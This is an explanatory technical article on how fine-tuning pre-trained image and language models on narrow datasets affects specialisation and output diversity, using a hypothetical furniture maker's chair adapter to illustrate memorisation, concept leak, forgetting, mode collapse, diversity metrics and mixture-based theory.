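# Specialisation and diversity when a pre-trained generative model is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset

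## Pre-training, fine-tuning and narrow datasets

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the data it was trained on. Developers usually build one in two stages. Pre-training fits the model to a very large and mixed collection, such as billions of captioned pictures from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a new and usually much smaller dataset, so that the model becomes good at one style, subject or kind of document. This often works well, but the outputs may start to look alike or copy the training examples, and the model may get worse at things it used to do well. People tend to call all of these problems a loss of diversity, although they have different causes. Whether there is a loss at all also depends on whether the fine-tuned model is compared with the model before fine-tuning or with the source of the fine-tuning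 examples.

### What a generative model is

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) defines a generative model as any model that takes a training set of samples from an unknown distribution and learns an estimate of that distribution. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible output, such as every string of words or every arrangement of pixels. The model generates an output by drawing at random from its estimated distribution. Someone who enters the same prompt ten times gets ten draws, and how much they differ depends on how widely the model spreads probability across possible outputs.

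Most generative models learn, exactly or approximately, by maximum likelihood. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the training examples. Probabilities must sum to one, so, as Goodfellow points out, raising the probability of some outputs lowers that of others. Training uses only a finite sample from the true distribution, and the distribution that best fits a sample puts all its probability on exactly those examples. A model that reached this optimum would only reproduce its training examples. Pre-training on billions of varied examples keeps a model far from it, but fine-tuning on 30 examples does not.

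A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training raises the probability the model gives to each token in existing text, given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text.

Most of the experiments on narrow fine-tuning generate images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Each training step adds a random amount of noise to an image, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Different starting noise gives a different image, even for the same prompt.

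A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator network, which turns random numbers into images, with a discriminator network, which estimates the probability that an image is real. They train in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. GANs are no longer the usual choice for generation, according to the lecture notes *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025), but some of the vocabulary for lost variety comes from them.

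### Fine-tuning and adapters

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the leading language models have upwards of a trillion weights and are pre-trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Stable Diffusion, an open image model that many researchers fine-tune, was trained on a collection of about five billion images. Pre-training at this scale produces a base model with a very broad distribution, and a prompt selects part of that distribution.

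Fine-tuning usually keeps the pre-training loss and changes the data. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes it as updating the pre-trained weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ by following the gradient that raises the probability of the new examples. For a language model, this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example pairs a prompt x with a response y, and training maximises the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t) over the response tokens. This sum does not include the old data, so abilities that the new examples do not use survive only to the extent that the updates happen not to disrupt them, unless the developer mixes in old data or samples from the base model.

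Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method of Hu and colleagues, freezes the base model and trains a small addition to it, the adapter:

W′ = W₀ + λBA

W₀ is one of the base model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, but it can change a layer's output only along r directions. B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W₀. For example, one attention matrix in the language model GPT-3 is 12,288 × 12,288, or about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. A begins with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and training starts from exactly the base model.

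A small adapter does not prevent overfitting. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA fits small and medium-sized datasets as well as full fine-tuning does, and 30 photographs are a very small dataset.

Two scale factors are easy to confuse. During training, Hu and colleagues multiply BA by α/r, where α is a constant that the developer sets. This factor affects what the adapter learns. With the common optimiser Adam, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab keeps α at 32 for every rank, which makes the factor 32 at rank 1 and 1/16 at rank 512, whereas Hugging Face's *LoRA 低秩适配*, a Chinese-language guide to training image adapters, sets α equal to r, so the factor is always 1.

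Users set the adapter weight λ only after training, when they generate with the finished adapter. The full formula is W′ = W₀ + λ(α/r)BA; the shorter version includes α/r in BA. In Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation for a widely used image-generation library, a weight of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the full update. Its examples include a weight of 0.7 and a schedule that drops from 1.5 to 0.2 during the generation of a single image. A weight of 1 applies an adapter as trained, but the strength of that update varies between adapters, since one developer may have trained much longer or at a higher learning rate than another. How λ affects variety has to be tested.

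### Few examples and similar examples

Thinking Machines Lab writes that post-training uses smaller datasets than pre-training and generally covers narrower domains. People use "narrow" to describe both small datasets and datasets that cover a narrow domain, but a dataset can be one without the other.

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) describes a small but varied dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 2,500 captioned images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes containing many kinds of objects. They went through the set 500 times to make the model memorise it. A set of 100,000 passport photographs would be the opposite case, large but nearly identical in layout.

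If the dataset is a small sample of a varied source, uniform output may well be an error, because the sample misses much of the source and training repeats each item many times. If the source itself is uniform, uniform output is faithful to it, and a larger sample from the same source would not make the output more varied.

How similar the examples in a dataset are also depends on whether one considers the whole collection or a single subject. For *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,706 images of anime characters, film characters, scenes, stuffed toys and art styles. The collection is varied, but each toy or scene has only 4 to 12 images. Examples can also resemble each other in unintended ways. According to *T-LoRA* (2025), image models trained on few pictures of a subject often overfit to its position and background as well as to the subject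 itself.

As a hypothetical example, a furniture maker fine-tunes an image model on 30 photographs of its own oak chairs. The captions use an invented word, "velmo", so that later prompts can use it to request the house style. An employee took all the photographs in one afternoon, from the same angle and beside the same workshop window. This dataset is narrow in both senses. The oak and the joints recur because they are part of the product, but the angle and the window recur only because of how the photographs were taken.

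### Four effects that pass for one

Suppose the maker asks for "a velmo chair in a living room" fifty times, each time with different starting noise, and every image shows the chair at the same angle with the same light from the left. Variety for that one prompt has fallen. *APT* (2025), a paper on training image models with limited data, attributes such overly similar compositions to the model memorising spatial layouts. *Per-Query Visual Concept Learning* (2025) says that image diversity and the match between image and prompt both tend to suffer as this kind of training goes on. Some of the drop in variety occurs because making oak chairs by a window more probable must make other images from the same prompt less probable.

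When the maker asks for "a steel office desk", the model produces a desk with oak legs, which the arithmetic does not explain. The prompt does not contain "velmo", and no training caption mentioned desks, but the trained style has leaked because the same weights serve every prompt. Yeh and colleagues call this concept leak and describe how to test for it with prompts that avoid the trained words. The fifty desks may differ from one another as much as before, but desks and chairs now differ less from each other. A diversity score computed within a single prompt would not detect this change.

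Memorisation is the reproduction of particular training examples. For example, the maker requests a velmo chair on a beach and the model returns photograph number 17, including the scratch on the left armrest. A model can memorise without losing variety relative to the dataset. If it returned each of the 30 photographs equally often, its output would be exactly as varied as its training data but would contain nothing new. A model can also lose variety without memorising, for example by drawing the same new chair every time.

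Forgetting means that the model gets worse at things the base model did well. When the maker asks for an orchid in a vase, for example, the petals come out smeared, even though no oak appears in the picture. In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) tested for this damage after fine-tuning image models on single subjects. They used each model to generate pictures of, for example, 102 kinds of flower, and measured how well those pictures served as a guide for classifying real photographs. For one version of Stable Diffusion, accuracy on the flowers fell by only 2.88 points on average over ten trained subjects, but the standard deviation across subjects was 12.21 points, so the average is a poor guide to the damage from training on any one subject. Standard scores of overall image quality showed little of this damage. With an adapter, the damage is reversible, because the base weights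 are kept and setting λ = 0 restores them.

### Mode collapse

Many writers call any of these effects "mode collapse", a term from GAN research. A mode is a peak of a distribution. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the name to generators that should learn a distribution with many peaks but produce samples from only a few.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already described the failure in 2014 as "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) explained in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that this happens because the discriminator judges each image separately, so its signal doesn't push the generator's images apart. They all move towards whichever image currently looks most real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator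 shifts to another, and neither settles. In the tutorial, Goodfellow mainly called this "mode collapse" and added that complete collapse is rare, while partial collapse, such as many pictures of the same dog, is common.

This mechanism arises from the contest between two networks and does not need a narrow dataset. Ordinary language and diffusion models train without a discriminator, so when the term is applied to language models, it describes the same symptom without the same cause. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, applied it to OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The post first attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. A correction then noted that the model had not been trained with RLHF. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*,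 defined the term as a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. It reported more collapse in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had produced by supervised fine-tuning, than in RLHF models.

The use of "mode collapse" has widened since. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of repetitive AI stories, defines it as a tendency to overfit to a small set of samples during training. *Generative AI mode collapse* extends the term to the recognisable look of images from the generator Midjourney. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, apply it to repetition that is visible only across many outputs. In 1.1 million poems from 16 language models, they found that every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems but also had a long tail of words it seldom used. The most common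 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of word occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 25% in a collection of published human poems. Matthews and Hamilton treat the human figure as a rough baseline because that collection has only 1,442 poems.

A model can overfit without overusing a particular word, and it can do either without losing a mode in the GAN sense. The term "mode collapse" is precise only relative to a stated distribution. It then means that the model's outputs concentrate on fewer kinds than that distribution contains. The reference distribution was the training data for GANs, human poetry for the poems, and the base model's outputs for text-davinci-002.

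### When narrowing is the aim

Given the prompt "chair", the base model generates office chairs, thrones and beanbags. The furniture maker does not want these for "velmo chair", and a fine-tuned model that still generated them would have failed. Variety for this prompt should therefore be much lower than in the base model.

It is more useful to compare the model's outputs with the target distribution, the source of the 30 photographs. This distribution covers roughly every chair the workshop makes, in any room and from any side. If the workshop also builds a rocking chair that nobody photographed, and the model never draws one, its outputs are narrower than the target. If the model draws some velmo chairs in pine, its outputs are more varied than the target, which is the opposite fault, called over-dispersion.

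The photographs alone are not enough to determine whether the workshop window is part of the target style, because that depends on the use. For a catalogue, the maker may want the same window and angle on every page, whereas a designer looking for ideas would want neither. Whether leak and forgetting matter also depends on the use. They do no harm as long as the maker generates only velmo chairs and switches the adapter off for everything else, but they matter as soon as a picture includes other objects with the chair, such as a steel desk and a vase of orchids.

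## How specialisation and diversity are measured

Most measures of specialisation and diversity start by turning outputs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate, already trained network computes from images or text. Similar items get similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For fifty pictures of velmo chairs, specialisation is how close their embeddings are to those of the 30 photographs, and diversity is how far they are from one another. Differences between items that don't change their embeddings don't affect these scores.

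### Closeness to the training data

The usual specialisation score is the average cosine similarity over every pair of one training image and one generated image. If the n training images have embeddings a_i and the m generated images have embeddings b_j, all scaled to length 1, the score is

S = (1/nm) Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j

*DreamBooth* (2022), which introduced a method for fine-tuning an image model on three to five pictures of one subject, computes S with two networks, CLIP and DINO. It prefers DINO because that network's training, which uses no labels, encourages it to pick out what is unique in an image. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, so it may barely distinguish two different yellow clocks that fit the same caption. Real photographs of the test subjects scored 0.774 with DINO and 0.885 with CLIP, so a good model should not be expected to reach 1.

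A model that ignored the prompt and returned its training photographs would score very well on S, so *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) advises reading S alongside CLIP-T, the similarity between each image and its prompt. A model that follows the prompt can still score lower because its images are more varied. *InstructBooth* (2023) compared pictures of a particular teddy bear playing tennis and found that DINO similarity favoured bears in the original pose, including one with three legs, over better likenesses in new poses. The comparison used seven images per method, some chosen for their flaws, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

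The Fréchet distance compares two whole sets. It fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each set of embeddings, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term of the Fréchet distance compares the centres of the two sets of embeddings, and the second compares their spreads. The common version for images, FID, uses embeddings from the Inception image classifier. A high FID can mean the outputs are in the wrong style, too uniform or too varied, and the number alone is not enough to identify which.

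FID also works poorly with 30 photographs, which are too few to estimate a covariance in 2,048 dimensions, and a model that copied all of them equally often would get a perfect score. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Image Generation via Cross-domain Correspondence*, got round this by training on 10 images drawn at random from a collection of roughly 300 to 2,700 and computing FID against the whole collection. The score therefore measured distance from the target distribution rather than from the 10 training images.

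To measure specialisation separately from diversity, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Image Generation*, trained a classifier to distinguish real images of the pre-training domain from real images of the target domain. They then ran the classifier on generated images and averaged the probabilities it assigned to the target domain. This method also needs far more target images than the fine-tuning set contains.

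### Copying and leak

To look for memorisation, one finds the training example nearest to each output x:

d(x) = min_j dist(x, t_j)

where t_j are the training examples. The novelty rate is the share of outputs for which d(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold is the hard part. Pixel distance misses a copy that the model has mirrored or cropped, whereas an embedding distance may flag a new chair merely for being in the right style. Genuine photographs kept out of training offer a way to calibrate it: if they typically lie 0.3 from their nearest training photograph, an output at 0.05 is suspicious. A smeared, unrecognisable chair counts as novel too.

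*FouRA* (Borse, Kadambi and colleagues, 2024) uses "distribution collapse" both for adapters that copy training images and for those that produce similar images from different starting noise. The distance from an output to its nearest training example can detect copying, but detecting similarity among outputs requires comparing them with each other.

To measure concept leak, *DreamBooth* generates random members of the subject's class, such as ordinary dogs after training on one particular dog, and computes their DINO similarity to photographs of that subject. A high value means the class has drifted towards the subject. Yeh and colleagues measure leaked style by prompting the base and fine-tuned models for the same picture in a style such as watercolour and comparing the texture statistics of the two results.

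### Distances between images

LPIPS is a distance between two images based on their activations inside an image-recognition network, and it agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. Its mean over all pairs of n outputs is the simplest diversity score:

D = 2/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i<j} LPIPS(x_i, x_j)

*DreamBooth* measures diversity as the average LPIPS distance between generated images of the same subject for the same prompt. A model that copies all 30 training photographs equally often still scores well on D.

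Ojha and colleagues devised intra-cluster LPIPS for this case. They generate 1,000 images, assign each to the training image with the lowest LPIPS distance, average the pairwise distances within each cluster, and then average over the clusters. Exact copying scores zero because every cluster contains identical images. In practice, overfitted models score well above zero. Plain fine-tuning on ten caricatures strongly overfitted but still scored 0.39, while the best method scored 0.53. The score is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same dataset but means little by itself.

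### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed an idea from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. They put the similarities between n outputs into an n × n matrix K, with 1 on the diagonal, and compute the eigenvalues λ_i of K/n. The similarity function must keep these from being negative, and they always sum to one, so they can be treated like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

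VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i), with 0 log 0 = 0

Suppose a model makes four chairs. The first two are identical, the last two are identical, and the pairs have nothing in common. Then

K =
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of K/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, so the Vendi score is 2, which is the number of different chairs. Four identical chairs would score 1 and four completely different ones would score 4.

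Real embeddings rarely give a similarity of 0. If the similarity between the two pairs were 0.8, which is plausible for oak chairs, the non-zero eigenvalues would be 0.9 and 0.1 and the score would fall to 1.38. The "effective number of chairs" therefore depends on the similarity function. The score also cannot exceed the number of outputs, so comparisons should use sets of equal size.

Unlike the Vendi score, average distance cannot be read as the number of kinds. For m equally common and completely different kinds, the average distance between two random draws is 1 − 1/m. Going from two kinds to four, or from ten to twenty, doubles the Vendi score, but average distance rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the first case and only from 0.90 to 0.95 in the second.

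### Collision probability and the ratio R

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, start from a simpler quantity, the probability that two independent outputs for the same prompt are the same. If a distribution p gives probability p(a) to output a, the collision probability is

C(p) = Σ_a p(a)²

and 1/C(p) is again an effective number. They compare a model q with a target p through the ratio

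R = C(q)/C(p)

R is 1 when the two are equally diverse, above 1 for mode collapse and below 1 for over-dispersion.

If the workshop makes four styles of chair equally often, the target's collision probability is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The fine-tuned model produces the same styles with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so its collision probability is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. R is therefore 0.52/0.25 = 2.08. The model's effective number of styles is 1/0.52 ≈ 1.9, compared with 4 for the target, although it still produces all four.

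Exact matching works for survey answers and single tokens, but long texts and images almost never match exactly. Skobelev and colleagues therefore replace exact matching with a similarity score k between 0 and 1, so C becomes the expected similarity of two independent outputs, E[k(Y, Y′)].

Collision probability gives more weight to common outputs than entropy does. With the same four probabilities, and zero similarity between different styles, the Vendi score would be about 2.6 instead of 1.9, and both values are valid. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) defines a family of such scores, which differ in how much rare kinds count. The order-2 version, 1/Σλ_i², equals 1/C when different kinds have zero similarity.

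### Measures for text

Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, scores a text by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU treats each output y_i in turn as the text and all the others as the references:

Self-BLEU = (1/n) Σ_i BLEU(y_i, {y_j : j ≠ i})

A high value means the outputs repeat one another. Some papers, such as *Multi-Novelty* (2025), report 1 minus this value so that higher means more diverse.

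The usual measure of variety in meaning is the mean distance between sentence embeddings e_i:

2/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(e_i, e_j))

Other measures first sort the outputs into groups. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes two. Semantic entropy groups outputs that imply one another and takes the entropy of the group sizes. NoveltyBench, a test of variety in language models, groups functionally equivalent outputs using a classifier trained on human annotations. Its distinct score is the number of groups.

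### How the scores mislead

Average similarity to the training set has a built-in bias against variety. Yeh and colleagues show this with an identity. For embeddings of length 1, with set averages ā and b̄,

1 − S = ½(‖ā − b̄‖² + Var(A) + Var(B))

where A is the training set and B the outputs. Suppose both sets have the same average and the training set has a variance of 0.2. Outputs that are just as varied get S = 0.8, while outputs with a variance of only 0.05 get 0.875. The narrower model seems more faithful. This is why Yeh and colleagues also report the squared centroid distance, ‖ā − b̄‖², when they plot fidelity against diversity. That measure ignores spread altogether, so it needs a diversity score beside it.

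In text, wording can become more varied while meaning converges. If ten stories share few phrases but are all about a lonely lighthouse keeper, Self-BLEU will be low and semantic entropy close to zero. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that semantic entropy correlated inconsistently with other diversity scores across three datasets. Texts can also vary in meaning but be similar in style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With embeddings that capture meaning, the mean pairwise distances were almost equal, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With embeddings that capture style, they were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Measuring only meaning would have suggested that the models were as diverse as people. If a model is fine-tuned on one author's style,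 the style embeddings would probably show the narrowing first.

Diversity metrics can also count errors as diversity. A chair with five legs lies further from the other chairs than a correct one does, and scrambled word order lowers Self-BLEU. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues that a reliable diversity metric must not reward nonsense or shuffled words. One remedy is effective semantic diversity, which *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) defines as the number of outputs that are both valid and distinct in meaning, divided by the number generated. This measure depends on an accurate test of validity, which is easier to write for code than for poems or chairs.

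Finally, a score for one prompt cannot show sameness across prompts. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measures diversity both for single prompts and for a pool of six, which range from the familiar to the odd, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. It asks a vision model about one attribute at a time, for example the shape of a cookie, and divides the entropy of the answers by its maximum, so that 0 means always the same shape and 1 means an even spread. Over 12 image models, the average was 0.44 for single prompts and 0.57 for the pool. Some gap is expected, because pooling cannot lower the entropy below the single-prompt average, but a change in the gap is informative. For example, if the model starts to make desks in oak, like the furniture maker's chairs, the pooled score for material could fall from 1 (an equal mix of oak chairs and steel desks) to 0 (everything in oak),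 while each single-prompt score stayed at 0.

### Checks against human judgement

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent check of image diversity measures against human judgement. It reports 24,591 judgements of which of two image sets was more diverse, covering five image models and 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as chairs and their style. Excluding ties, the Vendi score agreed with people about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to about 80% for the quarter of comparisons in which people saw a large difference.

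Human annotators also needed guidance. In a pilot with known answers, annotators comparing the diversity of sets of eight images were right 26.7% of the time without a named attribute to judge, and 53.3% of the time with one. Asking them to count the variants before answering raised accuracy to 77.9%. Apparently, which set is more diverse has no clear answer unless the attribute is specified.

Embeddings from the Inception classifier measured diversity well when a model repeatedly produced nearly the same image, but poorly when, for instance, the background changed and the animal stayed the same. This is a problem for narrow fine-tuning, where the subject should stay the same and the relevant variation is in pose, angle and setting.

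Agreement with human judgement can be much higher for a single well-defined attribute. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), 25 people judged which image in each of 22 pairs had less similar faces, and the mean similarity of face embeddings had a correlation of 0.91 with their choices. This was an easier test because the pairs came from two models that differed clearly in how similar their faces were.

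For text, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 measures could correctly rank sets of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. They didn't use human ratings, which are expensive and mix up diversity with quality. They separately varied the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items fell into them (balance), and how different the categories were (disparity). The workshop's missing rocking chair is a loss of variety, and the 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 model has lost balance. No measure responded to only one of the three. On sentences from Wikipedia, the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse, and its results changed with the embedding model. Su and colleagues advise against using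 it.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) notes that there has been little discussion of whether word-overlap scores, embedding scores and language-model judges agree with one another. None of these checks used models fine-tuned on a narrow dataset. Two versions of one adapter will often differ only slightly, so the 65% figure is a better guide to comparing them than the 80% figure, and a small difference in a single diversity score is weak evidence that one version is more diverse than the other.

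### The reference distribution

The Vendi score, mean LPIPS and Self-BLEU measure variation within a set without using reference data. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) calls this intrinsic diversity. Judging whether diversity is low still requires comparing the score with a baseline.

Suppose the base model, when prompted for a chair, spreads its outputs evenly over 20 kinds, giving a collision probability of 0.05. After fine-tuning, it spreads them evenly over the workshop's four styles, giving a collision probability of 0.25. Relative to the base model, R is 0.25/0.05 = 5, a severe collapse. Relative to the target distribution, R is 0.25/0.25 = 1, a perfect match. The ratio to the base model measures how far fine-tuning has narrowed the outputs, but only the ratio to the target shows whether it has narrowed them too far.

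The base model is a convenient reference because it can generate any number of samples, but it is not necessarily more diverse than the target. Three of the four language models that Skobelev and colleagues tested were less diverse than the human respondents even before fine-tuning on survey answers. If such a model kept its original level of diversity after fine-tuning, it would still be less diverse than the respondents.

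A model can match the target's diversity without matching the target itself. For example, a model that drew four kinds of plastic chair equally often would also have R = 1. Interpreting R therefore also requires a specialisation score or a style-by-style comparison of frequencies.

The target distribution is also the harder reference to obtain. Rassin and colleagues argue that reference images are difficult to collect and may themselves lack variety. Standard scores can also miss important variation. When they measured the mismatch between attribute frequencies in generated images and in training data, FID had almost no correlation with it. Recall, which measures how much of a reference set the outputs cover, correlated only weakly.

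If the fine-tuning set is used as the reference, its incidental details, such as the workshop window, become part of the standard. Photographs from other days and other rooms would correct this, even if they aren't good enough to train on. If there are none, the furniture maker can list the styles, angles and settings the chairs should appear in, decide roughly how often each should occur, and count how often each does in the generated images.

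## What theory predicts

The fine-tuning loss is computed from the training examples and has no term for the base model or the target distribution. How much the outputs narrow depends on how close training gets to the minimum of that loss and on what else constrains the model.

### The exact optimum is a copy

Let p̂(y) be the share of training examples equal to y, and q(y) the probability that the model gives to y. Training minimises the cross-entropy

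H(p̂, q) = −Σ p̂(y) log q(y)

This equals the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(p̂‖q) = Σ p̂(y) log(p̂(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence is zero when q = p̂ and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest for a model that only copies its training examples.

Copying is less obvious in a diffusion model, because the network only ever predicts noise. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, worked out the exact optimum for this case. In the simplest version of the process, the optimal estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image x is a weighted average of the training images x_n, with weights proportional to

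exp(−‖x − x_n‖²/2σ²)

where σ is the amount of noise. Suppose x lies at distance 1 from one photograph and 1.2 from another. At σ = 1 the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and the estimate is a blend of the two. At σ = 0.2 the nearer photograph gets 0.996. Generation ends at low noise, so the blend resolves into a single photograph. Baptista and colleagues proved that a generator using this optimum returns training images.

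Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly only makes copies of it, whereas a classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. Any useful generative model has therefore stopped short of a perfect fit.

### What keeps a model away from the optimum

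One obstacle to memorisation is limited capacity. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset size, different for each network, above which the network cannot represent the solution that copies its training data, and so will not memorise however long it trains. For language models, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models in that study memorised until they reached capacity, then began to generalise.

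Narrow datasets rarely come near these capacity limits. The smallest adapter that Skobelev and colleagues trained on survey answers has 10.9 million parameters. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter carries over from whole models to adapters, which nobody has shown, this adapter could store about 5 megabytes. A thousand product descriptions of 500 characters each take up half a megabyte.

Stopping training early matters more. Marion and Wu regard it as the main reason large diffusion models do not copy their training data, since the number of steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. By the same rule, a model fine-tuned on 30 photographs would begin copying after relatively few steps. A high learning rate can also help, because the copying solution usually lies in a very narrow valley of the loss, where training with large steps cannot settle.

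Unlike training from scratch, fine-tuning also starts from a model that already spreads probability over many plausible chairs. A short run of small updates leaves much of that spread in place, but nothing in the loss preserves it. When a small specialised dataset is instead mixed into pre-training, the large amount of other text limits overfitting. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), one language model saw a music dataset more than 33 times during pre-training, as 5% of the mix. When later fine-tuned on that dataset, it overfitted less than a model that was seeing the data for the first time.

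### A pull towards the base model

The simplest way to put the missing restraint into the loss is to add samples from the base model. Let p₀ be the base model's distribution and λ the weight on its samples (here λ is the strength of this pull, not the adapter weight). The loss is

L(q) = −Σ p̂(y) log q(y) − λ Σ p₀(y) log q(y) = −Σ [p̂(y) + λp₀(y)] log q(y)

The probabilities q(y) must sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero under that constraint makes q(y) proportional to p̂(y) + λp₀(y). These terms sum to 1 + λ, so

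q = (p̂ + λp₀)/(1 + λ)

The optimum is a plain mixture, in which the base model has a share of λ/(1 + λ).

Suppose the base model draws ten styles of chair equally often, and the dataset shows only one of them. At λ = 0.25, that style has probability (1 + 0.25 × 0.1)/1.25 = 0.82 after fine-tuning, and each of the others has probability 0.025/1.25 = 0.02. The last column below gives the effective number of styles, 1/C(q), where C is the collision probability.

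| λ | Trained style | Each other style | Effective styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 5.0 |

Variety returns slowly as λ increases. At λ = 1, base-model samples carry half of the weight in the loss, but the model has less than a third of the base model's effective styles. It is also less specialised, since 45% of its chairs are in a style the maker did not ask for. The mixture restores the nine missing styles in the base model's proportions, whether or not the workshop makes them.

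The target determines whether λ = 1 gives too little variety or too much. The model at λ = 1 has a collision probability of 0.325. If the workshop makes all ten styles equally often and the photographer happened to photograph only one, the target's collision probability is 0.1 and the ratio R is 3.25, so the model is still collapsed. If the workshop makes only the one style, the target's collision probability is 1 and R is 0.325, so the same model is badly over-dispersed.

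*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves closely related results for a model with two parts, one producing the old outputs and one the new. Let w be the weight on the old part. If the old and new outputs do not overlap, the loss on new data alone is −log(1 − w) plus a term that does not depend on w. The first term is 0.69 at w = 0.5 and 0.11 at w = 0.1, and it reaches its minimum only at w = 0, so the old part loses all its weight even if it modelled the old outputs perfectly. If some of the training data comes from the old distribution, the best w equals its share of the data, which agrees with the mixture above.

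The analysis also gives how fast the old behaviour is lost. Under gradient descent on the log-odds of w, the downward push equals w minus the average probability the model assigns to a new example having come from the old part. When old and new are very different, that probability is close to zero and the push is about w. The push weakens as w shrinks, so a limited training run leaves some of the old behaviour in place.

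Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish this loss of weight from drift, in which the old outputs keep their probability but become distorted. The smeared orchid looks more like drift. A mixture formula cannot describe drift, because it assumes that the base model's share of the output is as good as before.

### Reverse KL and the geometric mixture

KL is not symmetric. Cross-entropy corresponds to the forward direction, KL(p̂‖q), which grows without limit if the model gives almost no probability to something in the data. The reverse direction, KL(q‖p̂), is infinite if the model produces anything the data lacks. Minimising KL(q‖p̂) + λKL(q‖p₀) gives a geometric mixture instead of a plain one:

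q(y) ∝ [p̂(y) · p₀(y)^λ]^(1/(1+λ))

*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain and geometric mixtures of two equally weighted distributions. The plain mixture includes everything found in either distribution, while the geometric mixture includes only what is found in both, because it multiplies their probabilities and a zero in either makes the product zero. The geometric mixture also tends to be more concentrated.

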